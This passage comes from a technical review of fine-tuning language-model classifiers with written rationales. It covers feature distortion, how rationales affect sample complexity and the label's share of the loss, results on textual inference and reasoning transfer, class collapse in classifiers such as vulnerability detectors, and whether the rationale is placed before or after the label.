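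They explain the reversal with a simple linear model, in which one layer turns the input into features and a head turns the features into a prediction. Training changes the features only along directions that occur in the training inputs, while the head adapts to the changed features. In an invented example, the correct output is 2(x₁ + x₂), the pretrained feature is x₁ + x₂, and x₂ is zero in every training example. Training the head alone gives a multiplier of 2, which is correct for all inputs. If full fine-tuning starts with a head of zero and takes very small steps, it ends with a head of about 1.25 and a feature of about 1.60x₁ + x₂. The prediction is still 2x₁ on the training data, but an input with a nonzero x₂ now contributes 1.25x₂ instead of 2x₂. Stopping earlier wouldn't help, because the head would be even further from 2.

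The remedy is to train the head first and then the whole network. In the example, the head is already at 2 when the second stage starts, so nothing needs to change. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, this method was more accurate than full fine-tuning by 1 point on in-distribution data and 10 points on shifted data, and the features moved 10 to 100 times less.

The effect isn't universal. Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning could win when the pretrained features were weaker or the shift was small. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven fine-tuning methods and reports the opposite ranking, with head-only training the least robust to shifted images (61%) and full fine-tuning the most (73%). *FACT* (2026), which uses the distortion argument to study which examples to fine-tune on, acknowledges that the linear analysis is a simplification. Freezing a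 language model's features doesn't guarantee robustness either. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), classifiers trained on frozen features to detect malicious inputs scored 99% on in-distribution data but only about 23% to 30% on cleaned datasets, because the classifiers had learned superficial patterns.

None of these experiments included rationales. The distortion argument also depends on a head that is initialized randomly or at zero, whereas a model that generates its label as a word already has a pretrained output layer. Feature distortion is therefore a concern for full fine-tuning with a new head, but it gives no particular reason to think a rationale would help.

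### More supervision, but a smaller share of the loss

A rationale clearly adds supervision. Suppose it has 60 tokens and the pretrained model gives each correct token a probability of one in four. Each token then carries 2 bits and the whole rationale carries 120, compared with at most one bit for the label. Many of those bits reflect only phrasing, such as whether the annotator wrote "implies" or "suggests". But if even a tenth of the 120 bits concern whom the post insults and how, the rationale holds 12 times as much relevant information as the label.

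The same 60 rationale tokens also reduce the label's share of the training loss. If all tokens are weighted evenly, a one-token label is 1 of 61 terms, or 1.6%. Its share of the total loss can be even smaller. A model guessing between two labels has a loss of 0.69 on the label, while 60 tokens predicted with a probability of one in four add about 83, which leaves the label with less than 1% of the total. Training then adjusts the weights mostly to predict the wording of the rationales, which the model can also overfit. Ross and colleagues suspected this in their early trials, so they also included every example without its rationale. With 60-token rationales and an evenly weighted loss, the second copy would raise the label's share to only 2 of 62 terms, although the label would be the entire target in half of the examples.

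The imbalance also affects when to stop training. Keeping the version of the model with the lowest total loss on held-out data mostly means keeping the one that best predicts the rationales. Ross and colleagues avoided this by choosing the version by label accuracy.

Rationales provide extra supervision, which helps most when labels are scarce. They also reduce the label's share of the loss, and this reduction is the same with 1,000 examples as with 100,000. Rationales should therefore help with small training sets and become useless or harmful with large ones.

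### When written steps reduce the number of examples needed

*CoT Information* makes the first effect precise. Its simplest theorem assumes that each rule in a finite class H produces both a label and a rationale, that a single correct rule in H produced all the training data, and that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. The learner returns any rule that reproduces every training label and every rationale exactly. For a rule h, let a(h) be the probability that h gives the same label and the same rationale as the correct rule on a random post. I(ε) is the smallest value of −log a(h) among all rules whose label error is above ε. Then

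m = (log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

examples are enough for a label error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In words, the number of examples needed is the size of the class, on a log scale, divided by the evidence that one example gives against the bad rule that is hardest to catch.

A bad rule matches one random example with probability at most e^(−I), so it matches all m examples with probability at most e^(−mI). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them matches every example is at most |H|e^(−mI), which equals δ at the stated m.

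The class of 2⁶⁸ rules discussed earlier needed 1,000 labels. If every rule with more than 5% label errors also produced a wrong rationale for at least half of the posts, I(ε) would be at least log 2, or 0.69, and about 72 examples would be enough. I(ε) is never smaller than ε, so under these assumptions rationales can't increase the number of examples needed, though they don't reduce it if they are unrelated to the label.

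In simulations, the results were close to the theory's predictions. One task was to learn a small machine that accepts or rejects a string of ten symbols, with the machine's sequence of internal states as the rationale. The theory predicted that rationales would reduce the number of examples needed about 600-fold, and the measured reduction was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. In another task, where each step applied a threshold to a weighted sum of the last eight bits, the predicted reduction was 6-fold and the measured one about 5-fold. The benefit therefore varies by two orders of magnitude even among toy problems that fit the theory's assumptions perfectly.

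The theorem also has a version for shifted data, which measures label errors on the test distribution while a(h) still measures agreement on the training distribution. This version explains much about the username cue. When the cue perfectly predicts the training labels, labels alone give no evidence against the username rule. But if that rule would produce wrong rationales for half of the training posts, each example with a rationale gives 0.69 units of evidence against it. The evidence is zero again for a rule that uses the username only to choose the rationale's stock opening and gets the rest right.

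The least realistic assumption is that some rule reproduces every rationale exactly, since people phrase the same reason in many ways. *CoT Information* gives an extreme example in which the class contains a rule with perfect labels, but no rule ever gets a rationale right. A learner that counts an example as correct only if both the label and the rationale match cannot distinguish between the rules, while a learner that ignores the rationales will find a good one. Real training gives credit token by token and wouldn't fail so completely, but, as with the loss, fitting the rationale can get in the way of fitting the label.

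*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how the number of examples needed depends on the length of the reasoning. It models the learner as one next-token rule that runs T times, with the last token as the answer. It measures the complexity of the class of rules by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs to which the rules can assign labels in every possible combination. The table gives the dependence on T and d when tokens are binary and one rule in the class is always correct. It leaves out constants, the dependence on δ and some logarithmic factors.

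| Source | What the learner sees | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Final answers only | T · d / ε |
| Joshi and colleagues | All steps | d · log T / ε |
| Hanneke and colleagues | All steps | d · d* / ε |
| Altabaa and colleagues | All steps | d / ε |

Joshi and colleagues also proved that the factor T in the first row is unavoidable for some classes. For these classes, a learner that sees fewer than dT/2 final answers will probably have an error of at least 25%. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, showed that letting the learner see all the steps removes the dependence on length but introduces a second complexity measure, d*, which can be exponentially larger than d. They also showed that with final answers only, almost any growth rate between constant and proportional to T can occur. Altabaa, Lafferty and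 Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, removed the extra factor by training several models on random resamples of the data and taking a majority vote for each token. No method can improve on their rate by more than a constant factor.

Rationales probably reduce the number of training examples needed for classification only modestly. The reduction is largest when the answer comes at the end of a long computation, and deciding whether a post insults someone probably takes only a few steps. For a model with billions of weights, d is also so large that none of the bounds is informative at 1,000 examples.

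### Textual inference with 1,000 to 100,000 examples

In 2022, Ross and colleagues tested how the effect of rationales changes with the amount of training data. They used two sizes each of T5, BART and GPT-2, which have 140 to 774 million parameters and are small and old by current standards. The main task was textual inference on SNLI, with six training set sizes from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and five random seeds per setting. The models wrote the label before the rationale.

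The researchers compared accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test set with accuracy on several harder tests. One was HANS, the set built to expose shortcuts based on overlapping words. Another consisted of examples that people had edited to change the correct label. The researchers also used two hard subsets of the SNLI test set. For the first, they found features correlated with a label in the training data, such as "sleeping" and "nobody" with contradiction, and kept the test examples in which these features pointed to the wrong label. The second contained examples that a classifier got wrong when it saw only the hypothesis.

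The table shows results with 1,000 training examples for the four models with exact reported scores. Each cell gives the label-only accuracy, followed by the change in points from adding rationales.

| Model | Ordinary test | Edited examples | HANS | Misleading features | Hypothesis-only errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 75.4 (+0.21) | 57.9 (+1.04) | 51.3 (+0.96) | 56.9 (+1.41) | 59.8 (−0.18) |
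| GPT-2 medium | 66.4 (+1.12) | 48.8 (+0.80) | 52.7 (+1.42) | 47.6 (+3.61) | 48.7 (+0.59) |
| BART-large | 84.6 (+1.05) | 71.2 (+1.75) | 50.2 (+0.44) | 73.8 (+2.04) | 73.7 (+1.56) |
| T5-large | 84.0 (+0.26) | 71.1 (+0.62) | 51.5 (−1.13) | 75.5 (−0.42) | 74.3 (−0.10) |

Most of the changes are positive but small. BART-large's gain of 1.75 points on the edited examples is about five times its standard error, while GPT-2's gain of 3.61 points on the misleading features is less than twice its standard error. HANS is not very informative at this size, because its two answers are equally common and the label-only models score between 50% and 53%, hardly better than guessing.

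With larger training sets, rationales began to hurt most models, but not BART-large. They lowered accuracy on both hard subsets and widened the gap between easy and hard examples, and for BART-base they also lowered accuracy on HANS. Rationales made both T5 models worse on HANS at every training size, but with 5,000 or more training examples they narrowed T5-large's gap between easy and hard examples.

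Within a model family, larger models generally gained more from rationales, or lost less, than smaller ones. This pattern doesn't hold across families, so size alone doesn't predict the outcome. Changes in ordinary accuracy don't fully explain the changes in robustness, since the correlation between the two was as low as about 0.5 for some tests. Longer training targets alone don't produce the gains, because shuffling the rationales among the examples mostly lowered accuracy.

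The researchers repeated the experiment on commonsense questions with five answer options, using up to 7,598 examples. Rationales generally helped the large BART and GPT-2 models but tended to hurt the other four models at the largest training size. This evidence is weaker because most of the gains on hard questions were about the size of their standard errors. The researchers suggest that rationales may matter less here because there are fewer false cues to correct. They found 43 features significantly correlated with the answer, compared with 3,496 in SNLI.

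This is broadly what one would expect if rationales add less as labels accumulate but still compete with the label in the loss. The experiment doesn't isolate that explanation, because the researchers didn't vary the label's weight in the loss. A large training set also doesn't always favour training on labels alone. When Ludan and colleagues planted a cue that perfectly predicted the label, rationales had a bigger advantage at 4,000 examples than at 1,000. Their extra examples all fit the cue, whereas extra SNLI examples include many that break the usual patterns. The number of examples that distinguish the real rule from shortcuts probably matters more than the total. One study also put the rationale before the label and the other put it after, which could explain part of the difference.

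### Longer training and the dip in transfer

A model may need more training to learn long rationales than to learn labels, so a comparison that stops too early can make rationales look worse than they are. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a clear case of this in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They fine-tuned several pretrained models on 20,480 maths problems with long chains of reasoning, which another model had written and a program had filtered for correct answers. They tested the models on maths and on subjects absent from the training data, such as science and programming.

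After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter model had improved greatly at maths but gained little on some other tests and got worse on others. With eight passes, scores on many of these tests first fell, then rose above their starting level. Meanwhile, the model's answers grew much longer early on and then became shorter. Ren and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model first imitates the look of long reasoning and only later learns to use it.

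Training repeatedly on the same examples did less harm than is usually feared. With the number of training steps and the batch size held fixed, eight passes through about 2,560 examples gave better results on most tests than one pass through all 20,480. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, eight passes scored 59.9% and one pass scored 46.8%. Clear overfitting appeared only when the researchers doubled the learning rate, never lowered it during training, and made 16 passes, at which point even maths scores fell.

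They also trained on the same problems with the exploratory reasoning removed, leaving a short worked solution and the answer. The table shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, a broader multiple-choice test.

| Model | Test | Before fine-tuning | Short solutions | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | GPQA-Diamond | 44.1% | 48.3% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | MMLU-Pro | 61.8% | 69.1% | 74.4% |
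| Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 39.7% | 45.1% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro | 55.2% | 60.9% | 69.5% |
| InternLM2.5-20B | GPQA-Diamond | 20.9% | 35.7% | 41.4% |
| InternLM2.5-20B | MMLU-Pro | 34.3% | 48.3% | 61.5% |

Training on long reasoning gave the higher score in every comparison. Some of the improvement over the untrained models may come from learning to give a valid answer, since InternLM started below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but that can't easily explain the differences between the last two columns. The benefit depended on the quality of the solutions and the strength of the model. Training on human-written solutions of mixed quality lowered Qwen3-14B's GPQA-Diamond score to 38.4%, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or nothing from long reasoning on any test, even after extended training.

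Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, observed nearly the reverse. In one of their tasks, a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the shifted test. For a Llama model with 11 billion parameters, accuracy on the shifted test peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 and then declined, while the loss on in-distribution test data continued to improve. Normal checks for overfitting would therefore have missed the decline. The results probably differ from those of Ren and colleagues because the shifted card game contradicts the rule the model learned in training, so more training on that rule does harm, whereas a science test doesn't contradict the maths solutions a model was trained on.

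Only some of this carries over to classification. Neither study trained a model on bare labels, and even Ren and colleagues' short solutions explain the answer. Their reasoning traces could run to thousands of tokens, while the rationales in most classification datasets are a sentence or two, so a classifier has much less to learn slowly. Filtering by correct answers also works better in maths. Bad reasoning rarely leads to the right number, but when there are only two labels it leads to the right one about half the time by luck, and the filter then keeps it.

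The advice about training length carries over more easily. A fair test should compare label-only and rationale models at several points in training, ideally on shifted validation data, because in-distribution loss can mislead. However, longer training doesn't seem to be enough to make rationales useful in general, since extra passes over the training data weren't enough in Zhu and colleagues' search over training settings.

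## Collapse toward a single predicted class

A classifier can also fail on shifted data through class collapse, in which it gives nearly every input the same label regardless of content. This differs from polarised confidence, where nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1 but both labels still occur. A collapsed moderation classifier might flag 98 of every 100 posts from a new forum, yet it would appear highly accurate if tested only on offensive posts.

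Several different faults produce this symptom. A simplified model of a classifier helps to separate them:

log-odds(offensive | post) = b + s · signal(post) + c · cue(post)

The signal is the evidence in the post's content, positive if it points to offence and negative if it points away. The factor s is 1 for posts like those in the training data. The cue is 1 if the post contains a false cue, such as a username, and 0 otherwise, and c is the weight the classifier learned to give the cue. The constant b doesn't depend on the post. The classifier flags a post if the log-odds exceed a threshold t, normally 0. The classifier collapses when the constant parts outweigh the signal for almost every post.

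| Cause of collapse | What happens in the formula |
|---|---|
| Reversion to the training label frequencies | s shrinks on unfamiliar posts, so b decides the label |
| Bias inherited from the base model | b is already far from 0 before fine-tuning, which doesn't correct it |
| Moved decision threshold | t is in the wrong place for the test data, although the posts are in a sensible order |
| False cue in every test item | cue(post) is always 1, so c acts as another constant |

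### Reversion to the training label frequencies

Researchers have often assumed that neural networks behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that the outputs often drift toward one fixed value instead. That value is close to the best guess a network could make with no information about the input, which they define as

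f* = argmin over f of (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

where L is the training loss, the yᵢ are the N training labels, and f is a single output used for every input. With the usual classification loss, f* is the mix of labels in the training data. If 80% of the labels are positive, the constant guess with the lowest average loss is an 80% probability of "positive".

Each layer of a network multiplies its features, the internal numbers computed from an input, by a matrix of weights and typically adds constants. After training, the matrices respond strongly to only a few directions in the space of features, mostly the ones that training inputs use. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so multiplication shrinks them, and the effect grows from layer to layer. The constants stay the same size, so they come to dominate the output, which is why predictions collapse toward a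 single class. When Kang and colleagues computed the output from the constants alone, it closely matched f*.

Suppose 80% of the training labels are positive. The constant b is then ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. An item with a signal of −3 has log-odds of 1.386 − 3 = −1.614, so the classifier correctly labels it negative. If the signal shrinks to a fraction s of its original size, the log-odds become 1.386 − 3s, which is positive once s falls below about 0.462. The classifier then labels the item positive, even though the remaining signal still favors negative.

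| Signal remaining | Probability of "positive", 80% positive labels | Probability of "positive", balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17% | 5% |
| 50% | 47% | 18% |
| 25% | 65% | 32% |
| 0% | 80% | 50% |

With balanced labels, b is 0 and an item's predicted class never changes, so reversion makes the output uncertain rather than pushing it toward a fixed class. In practice b is rarely exactly 0, and even a b of 0.1 would give every item the same label once the signal had vanished. The probabilities would all be about 52%, however, so anyone who checked the scores would see that the predictions were highly uncertain.

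Kang and colleagues found this pattern on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. They measured the size of a shift by how easily a small separate model could distinguish the test inputs from training inputs. The larger the shift, the closer the network's outputs were to f*. The image tests included sketches of objects from a photograph dataset, blurred faces, and skin lesions from patients in a different country. The text test used Amazon reviews by people who hadn't written any of the training reviews. To strengthen that shift, the researchers kept only the shifted reviews that the classifier got wrong. Such reviews probably give a weak signal even without a shift, so the evidence for text is limited.

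Images of digits altered to fool the network were an exception, producing larger features than normal digits and outputs further from f*. Networks that estimated age from a face were another. They gave higher ages as the researchers added speckled noise, perhaps because they treated uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore push the output away from the default if it contains something the network responds to.

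According to *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026), when a network predicts an unbounded number from a few inputs, its predictions tend to diverge far from the training data. Reversion to a constant is more likely with many inputs, bounded outputs such as probabilities, and layers that rescale the features. Bounded outputs don't guarantee reversion, because a probability can approach 1 as the log-odds grow without limit. Rocha and colleagues cite an earlier result that some common networks become arbitrarily confident far from their training data.

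The answers a fine-tuned language model defaults to may depend on the labels of its hardest training examples. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. They called a question unfamiliar if the pretrained model did badly on it. In one training set, the four answers were equally common among familiar questions, but the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the fine-tuned model's predictions approached half B and half C rather than the overall mix of answers in the training set.

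They also ran a two-way version, in which the model judged whether a given answer was correct. Half of the familiar training answers were correct. When all the unfamiliar ones were correct too, the model moved toward "correct" on unfamiliar test items, and when all of them were wrong it moved toward "incorrect". Balancing the training set as a whole therefore may not prevent collapse. Suppose a balanced set of 1,000 posts includes 100 in a slang the base model barely knows, and 90 of those are offensive. By this account, the classifier would tend to flag any post in unfamiliar slang. (The test questions came from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data, so the experiment shows what happens on gaps in a model's knowledge, not on data from a new source.)

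The 2023 study includes a theoretical result that fits this finding. In a simplified network, the final constant depends only on the labels of the training points nearest the decision boundary. The network's default matches the overall label frequencies only if those points have the same mix of labels as the rest.

Developers can use this tendency by choosing a safer default. In the 2024 study, a model trained with unfamiliar trivia questions relabelled "I don't know" gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. Putting the same number of "I don't know" labels on random questions didn't have this effect. A moderation team could similarly apply the label "send to a person" to the training posts that are hardest for its base model.

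### Bias inherited from the base model

A base model can favour one label before fine-tuning. *Beyond Performance* (2024) measured this bias in ten language models on 279 classification tasks. The bias was smaller in larger models, in models trained to follow instructions, and in models given worked examples in the prompt. Substantial bias remained even after the researchers corrected the models' scores for it or fine-tuned the models on a few examples.

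Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, found a much more extreme skew toward one class in models used to detect security flaws. Their test set has 834 samples of Linux kernel code, in 417 pairs of a vulnerable version and its patched version, with 628 samples from 2024 or earlier and 206 from 2025. They tested eight unmodified models and 15 variants made by fine-tuning three base models with LoRA on five vulnerability datasets. Each model classified every sample twice, once with a hint about the type of flaw to look for and once without.

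To describe the errors, they defined the directional failure index:

index = accuracy on vulnerable code − accuracy on safe code

The accuracies are averages over the versions with and without the hint. A model that always answers "vulnerable" has an index of +100 points, and one that always answers "safe" has −100. Among the unmodified models, the index on the older samples ranged from −85.5 for GPT-4.1-mini to +94.8 for DeepSeek-R1, and both had an average accuracy of about 50%. The best detection score of any model, averaged over old and new samples, was 52.1%, which could easily be luck because it was the highest of 23 results.

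The table shows results on the older samples for some of the unmodified models and for every variant of Llama 3.1. Each accuracy cell gives the accuracy on vulnerable code first and on patched code second.

| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with hint | Directional failure index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7% / 93.6% | 8.0% / 91.1% | −85.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 96.1% / 4.5% | 98.7% / 0.7% | +94.8 |
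| Mistral 7B | 88.2% / 10.5% | 20.1% / 73.9% | +11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unmodified | 31.2% / 68.2% | 26.8% / 72.6% | −41.4 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on MegaVul | 22.0% / 77.7% | 21.7% / 72.3% | −53.2 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on LineVul | 0.3% / 89.8% | 2.9% / 89.5% | −88.1 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on PrimeVul | 1.0% / 97.8% | 2.5% / 90.4% | −92.4 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on VDISC | 90.4% / 7.3% | 94.9% / 5.4% | +86.3 |
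| Llama, fine-tuned on Devign | 0.0% / 4.1% | 0.0% / 3.2% | −3.7 |

Two of the indexes near zero are misleading. Mistral leaned heavily toward "vulnerable" without the hint and heavily toward "safe" with it, and these biases cancel out in the average. The Devign variant of Llama gave a usable answer for only about 4% of samples, and Zibaeirad and Vieira count a missing answer as wrong for either class.

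Llama's results don't support Zibaeirad and Vieira's conclusion that the base model's preference dominates fine-tuning. Fine-tuning moved Llama's index from −41 to as low as −92 or as high as +86, depending on the dataset. Llama offers the clearest comparison because its unmodified and fine-tuned versions are the same size. The unmodified DeepSeek-R1 has 7 billion parameters, while its fine-tuned variants started from a 32-billion version. All five variants leaned toward "safe" on the older samples, but the unmodified 32-billion model wasn't tested, so it is unclear what fine-tuning changed.

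The other base model, Qwen3-4B, gave a usable answer for only 37% of the older samples before fine-tuning. Its fine-tuned variants did so for 80% to 96% of them, which explains most of their apparent improvement. None of the 15 variants scored above 50.4% overall. Fine-tuning therefore changed which answer the models preferred without teaching them to recognise the flaws, as Zibaeirad and Vieira argue.

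Training label frequencies don't fully explain the preferences either. Most of the five datasets contain few vulnerable functions, so the researchers repeated those examples, 15 to 20 times in three datasets and twice in Devign. By the reported counts, about 62% of the Devign training examples were then vulnerable. Yet Qwen fine-tuned on Devign detected only 1% of vulnerable samples and classified nearly everything as safe. After repetition, slightly more than half of the VDISC examples were vulnerable, which fits the shift in Llama's index to +86, but Qwen's index after training on the same data was −39. The preferred class seems to depend on the combination of base model and dataset.

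Poor labels may also contribute. In some of these datasets, a single fix to the kernel can touch many functions, and only one of them may contain the flaw. Zibaeirad and Vieira found that the same vulnerability could have contradictory labels, and that about 31% of the overlapping samples they checked were labeled with the wrong type of flaw. On a balanced test drawn from the training datasets, the models scored near chance even on samples they had trained on. If a model can't learn to predict the labels from the code, a constant guess is the best way to reduce its loss. Collapse can then begin during training and appear on familiar data too.

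### Moved thresholds and cues in every post

Repeating rare examples, as Zibaeirad and Vieira did, can itself move the decision threshold. If a developer included every offensive training post 20 times, an ideal learner would add ln 20, or about 3.0, to the log-odds of every post. A post with a 10% chance of being offensive would get a score of 69%, and the classifier would flag every post whose real chance was above about 5%. On a forum where most posts are slightly rude, it could flag nearly all of them.

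The order of the posts doesn't change, so raising t by 3.0 undoes the damage exactly. That makes a moved threshold the easiest of the four faults to repair. A new threshold can't restore a signal that has shrunk to nothing, and it can only partly compensate when unfamiliar posts lose their signal to different degrees.

A false cue in every test item has a similar effect, but for a different reason. In the earlier example, usernames appeared in 90% of offensive training posts and 10% of inoffensive ones, so a username added about 2.2 to the log-odds that a post was offensive. If the new test set contains only replies that begin with a username, every post gets the extra 2.2, and the classifier flags any post whose content alone gives it more than a 10% chance of being offensive. On a site without usernames, the same classifier subtracts 2.2 from every post and flags only those with more than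 a 90% chance.

The correlation between predictions and the cue can't detect this problem, because every reply contains a username and a correlation is undefined when the cue never varies. A test set that mixes posts with and without usernames might reveal the shortcut clearly, but the replies would show only that the classifier flags almost everything. Deleting the usernames and running the classifier again would show whether they are the cause. If the other posts on the platform lack usernames, moving the threshold instead would make the classifier worse on them.

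### How common scores hide collapse

On balanced pairs of vulnerable and patched code, a classifier that always answers "vulnerable" has 50% precision and 100% recall. Its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7%. The table compares it with three other hypothetical classifiers on the same pairs.

| Classifier | Accuracy | F1 for "vulnerable" | Macro-F1 | Directional failure index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
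| Always answers "vulnerable" | 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% | +100 |
| Always answers "safe" | 50% | 0% | 33.3% | −100 |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Flags 60% of vulnerable and 40% of safe code | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The last classifier is the only one with any skill, but its F1 is almost 7 points below that of the first. This happens with real models too. GraphCodeBERT, an older code classifier that Zibaeirad and Vieira tested on the shorter samples, had an F1 of 61.5% on the data up to 2024. That is well above its accuracy of 50.5%, but below the F1 for always answering "vulnerable" on balanced data.

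The directional failure index, which equals recall plus the false-positive rate minus 100 points, shows only which class a classifier favors, so it should be read alongside recall minus the false-positive rate. Random guessing and perfect classification both have an index of 0, but recall minus the false-positive rate is 0 for random guessing and 100 points for perfect classification.

Unbalanced test sets can make collapse look like robustness. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, trained small classifiers to predict whether US workers earned more than $50,000, then tested them on workers from other states. They compared classifiers trained on the original tables with classifiers trained on a language model's numerical representations of the same data. They count a classifier as collapsed on a test set if it predicts no positives or no negatives, and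 they define the collapse ratio as the share of training configurations that end this way. (Their reported ratios also include near-collapses.)

A collapsed classifier's accuracy is the share of examples in the class it always predicts. If low earners make up 60% of one state and 85% of another, a classifier that always predicts "low" appears to improve by 25 points when it moves from the first state to the second. Mattioli and colleagues found that collapsed classifiers can also create a false correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on shifted data, which could badly mislead a developer who relied on it to choose a model. Their classifiers weren't fine-tuned language models, but the arithmetic is the same for any classifier.

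Some simple checks expose collapse and help to find its cause:

- Count how often the classifier predicts each class, separately for every test set and prompt, and compare the counts with the true labels.
- Report accuracy on each class, and count missing or invalid answers separately.
- On matched pairs, count the pairs where both answers are right. A constant classifier gets none, while random guessing gets a quarter.
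- Calculate ROC-AUC if scores are available. A high value alongside one-sided labels points to a misplaced threshold.
- Run the base model on the same test before fine-tuning, and give both models some empty or meaningless inputs. A strong preference on those inputs can't come from their content.
- Sort the test items by how unfamiliar they are. With reversion, the scores should move toward a common value as unfamiliarity grows.
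- Add or delete any cue that appears in all the test items.

### Whether rationales prevent collapse

Very few published experiments can show whether rationales affect this collapse, because doing so requires training matching models with and without rationales, testing them on shifted data, and reporting their predictions for each class. Most comparisons give only overall accuracy or F1. Huang and colleagues' test on patched code is an exception. Rationales reduced the directional failure index from about +92 to +16 but left the models barely able to separate vulnerable from patched code.

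In *Two-Stage Reasoning-Infused Learning*, Henrichsen and Krebs (2025) report results for each class, but only on in-distribution data. They fine-tuned two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 16,000 short texts, each labelled with one of six emotions. One copy learned to write only the emotion, and the other learned to write a rationale first. Another model of the same size generated the rationales from each text and its correct emotion. That model had been trained on about 350,000 examples of reasoning in subjects such as maths, code and science.

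Rationales raised accuracy on 2,000 test texts from 49.7% to 58.4%, a gain of 8.7 points. The gain was very uneven.

| Emotion | Share of test texts | Accuracy, label-only | Accuracy, with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 34.8% | 73.5% | 75.5% |
| Sadness | 29.1% | 44.3% | 63.9% |
| Anger | 13.8% | 40.7% | 44.7% |
| Fear | 11.2% | 32.7% | 50.9% |
| Love | 8.0% | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Surprise | 3.3% | 13.8% | 1.5% |

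The model trained with rationales correctly classified only one of the 66 texts in "surprise", the smallest class, compared with about nine for the label-only model. It labelled nearly all of the rest as joy or sadness. However, it was less biased toward joy, the most common class, and mislabelled 107 sad texts as joyful, compared with 169 for the label-only model. When every emotion counts equally, rationales raised average accuracy by about 5 points instead of 8.7.

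Both models were trained on labels with the same imbalance, so imbalance alone can't explain why one did so much worse on "surprise". Henrichsen and Krebs suggest that the rationale generator, which was trained on very different subjects, produced poor rationales for a rare emotion, and that the classifier learned false patterns from them. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by giving the classifier better rationales for "surprise". Both models were also weak on this task, since always answering "joy" would be right 34.8% of the time.

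Rationales might not reliably prevent reversion. The 2024 study of unfamiliar examples found that models fall back on the kind of response they learned to give to such examples, for written answers as well as single letters. A rationale-first model could fall back on a typical rationale. If most of the hard training posts came with "this post does not imply anything offensive", the model might write that about any post it couldn't interpret, and then give the label that matches.

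Rationales can also pass on the biases of the model that wrote them. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to detect vulnerabilities from the reasoning of two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which differed in their tendencies toward false alarms and missed flaws. Training on a mixture of their reasoning gave better results than training on either model's alone, which the researchers attribute to a better balance between the two kinds of error. The model also did better than a version trained to answer without reasoning, especially on types of flaw that weren't in the training data.

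But even after learning to reason, the model shifted toward one answer when the researchers trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it examples to copy. The highest reward required the right verdict and, for vulnerable code, the right type of flaw. After this training, the model missed a much larger share of vulnerable code. The researchers suspect it learned to answer "benign" because naming the exact flaw was much harder, and they left this training out of the final model.

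A rationale-first model that predicts one class too often may be harder to correct than a label-only model. A developer can often correct a label-only model by raising or lowering its threshold, but a moderate change in the threshold has little effect once a rationale has nearly determined the label. The developer would instead need a threshold on vote shares across several rationales, as in Zhu and colleagues' confidence scores. Generating those rationales multiplies the computation needed for every prediction.

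## Whether the rationale comes before or after the label

The order of the rationale and the label matters even when the training targets contain the same words, because it determines whether the classifier has to write its own rationale before it can give a label.

### How the rationale gives away the label

The rationales in recent experiments often come from a model that is given the correct label and explains it. Given the post about the apes and the label "Not offensive", such a model might write "this post does not imply anything offensive." In rationale-first training, the classifier processes that sentence before it predicts the label, so it can predict the label correctly without using the post. At test time, it has to generate the rationale itself, without the correct label. If its rationale begins with "This post implies that", it will probably go on to predict "Offensive".

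*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) calls this a train-inference mismatch, because the training rationales depend on information the model lacks when in use. According to *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking* (2024), the label comes to depend on the rationale rather than the input, so a small error or irrelevant remark in the rationale can change the label. Small models are especially prone to this because they make more mistakes when writing rationales.

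If a classifier always bases its label on its own rationale, and 70% of its rationales point to the right label, its accuracy is 70%, even if a label-only version of the same model would get 80% by judging the posts directly. If it used the rationale only half the time and otherwise judged the post directly with 80% accuracy, its accuracy would be about 75%. The label's loss doesn't reveal this problem, because it is close to zero on the training examples, and also on held-out examples if the developer supplies their rationales. The problem appears only when the classifier has to write its own rationales.

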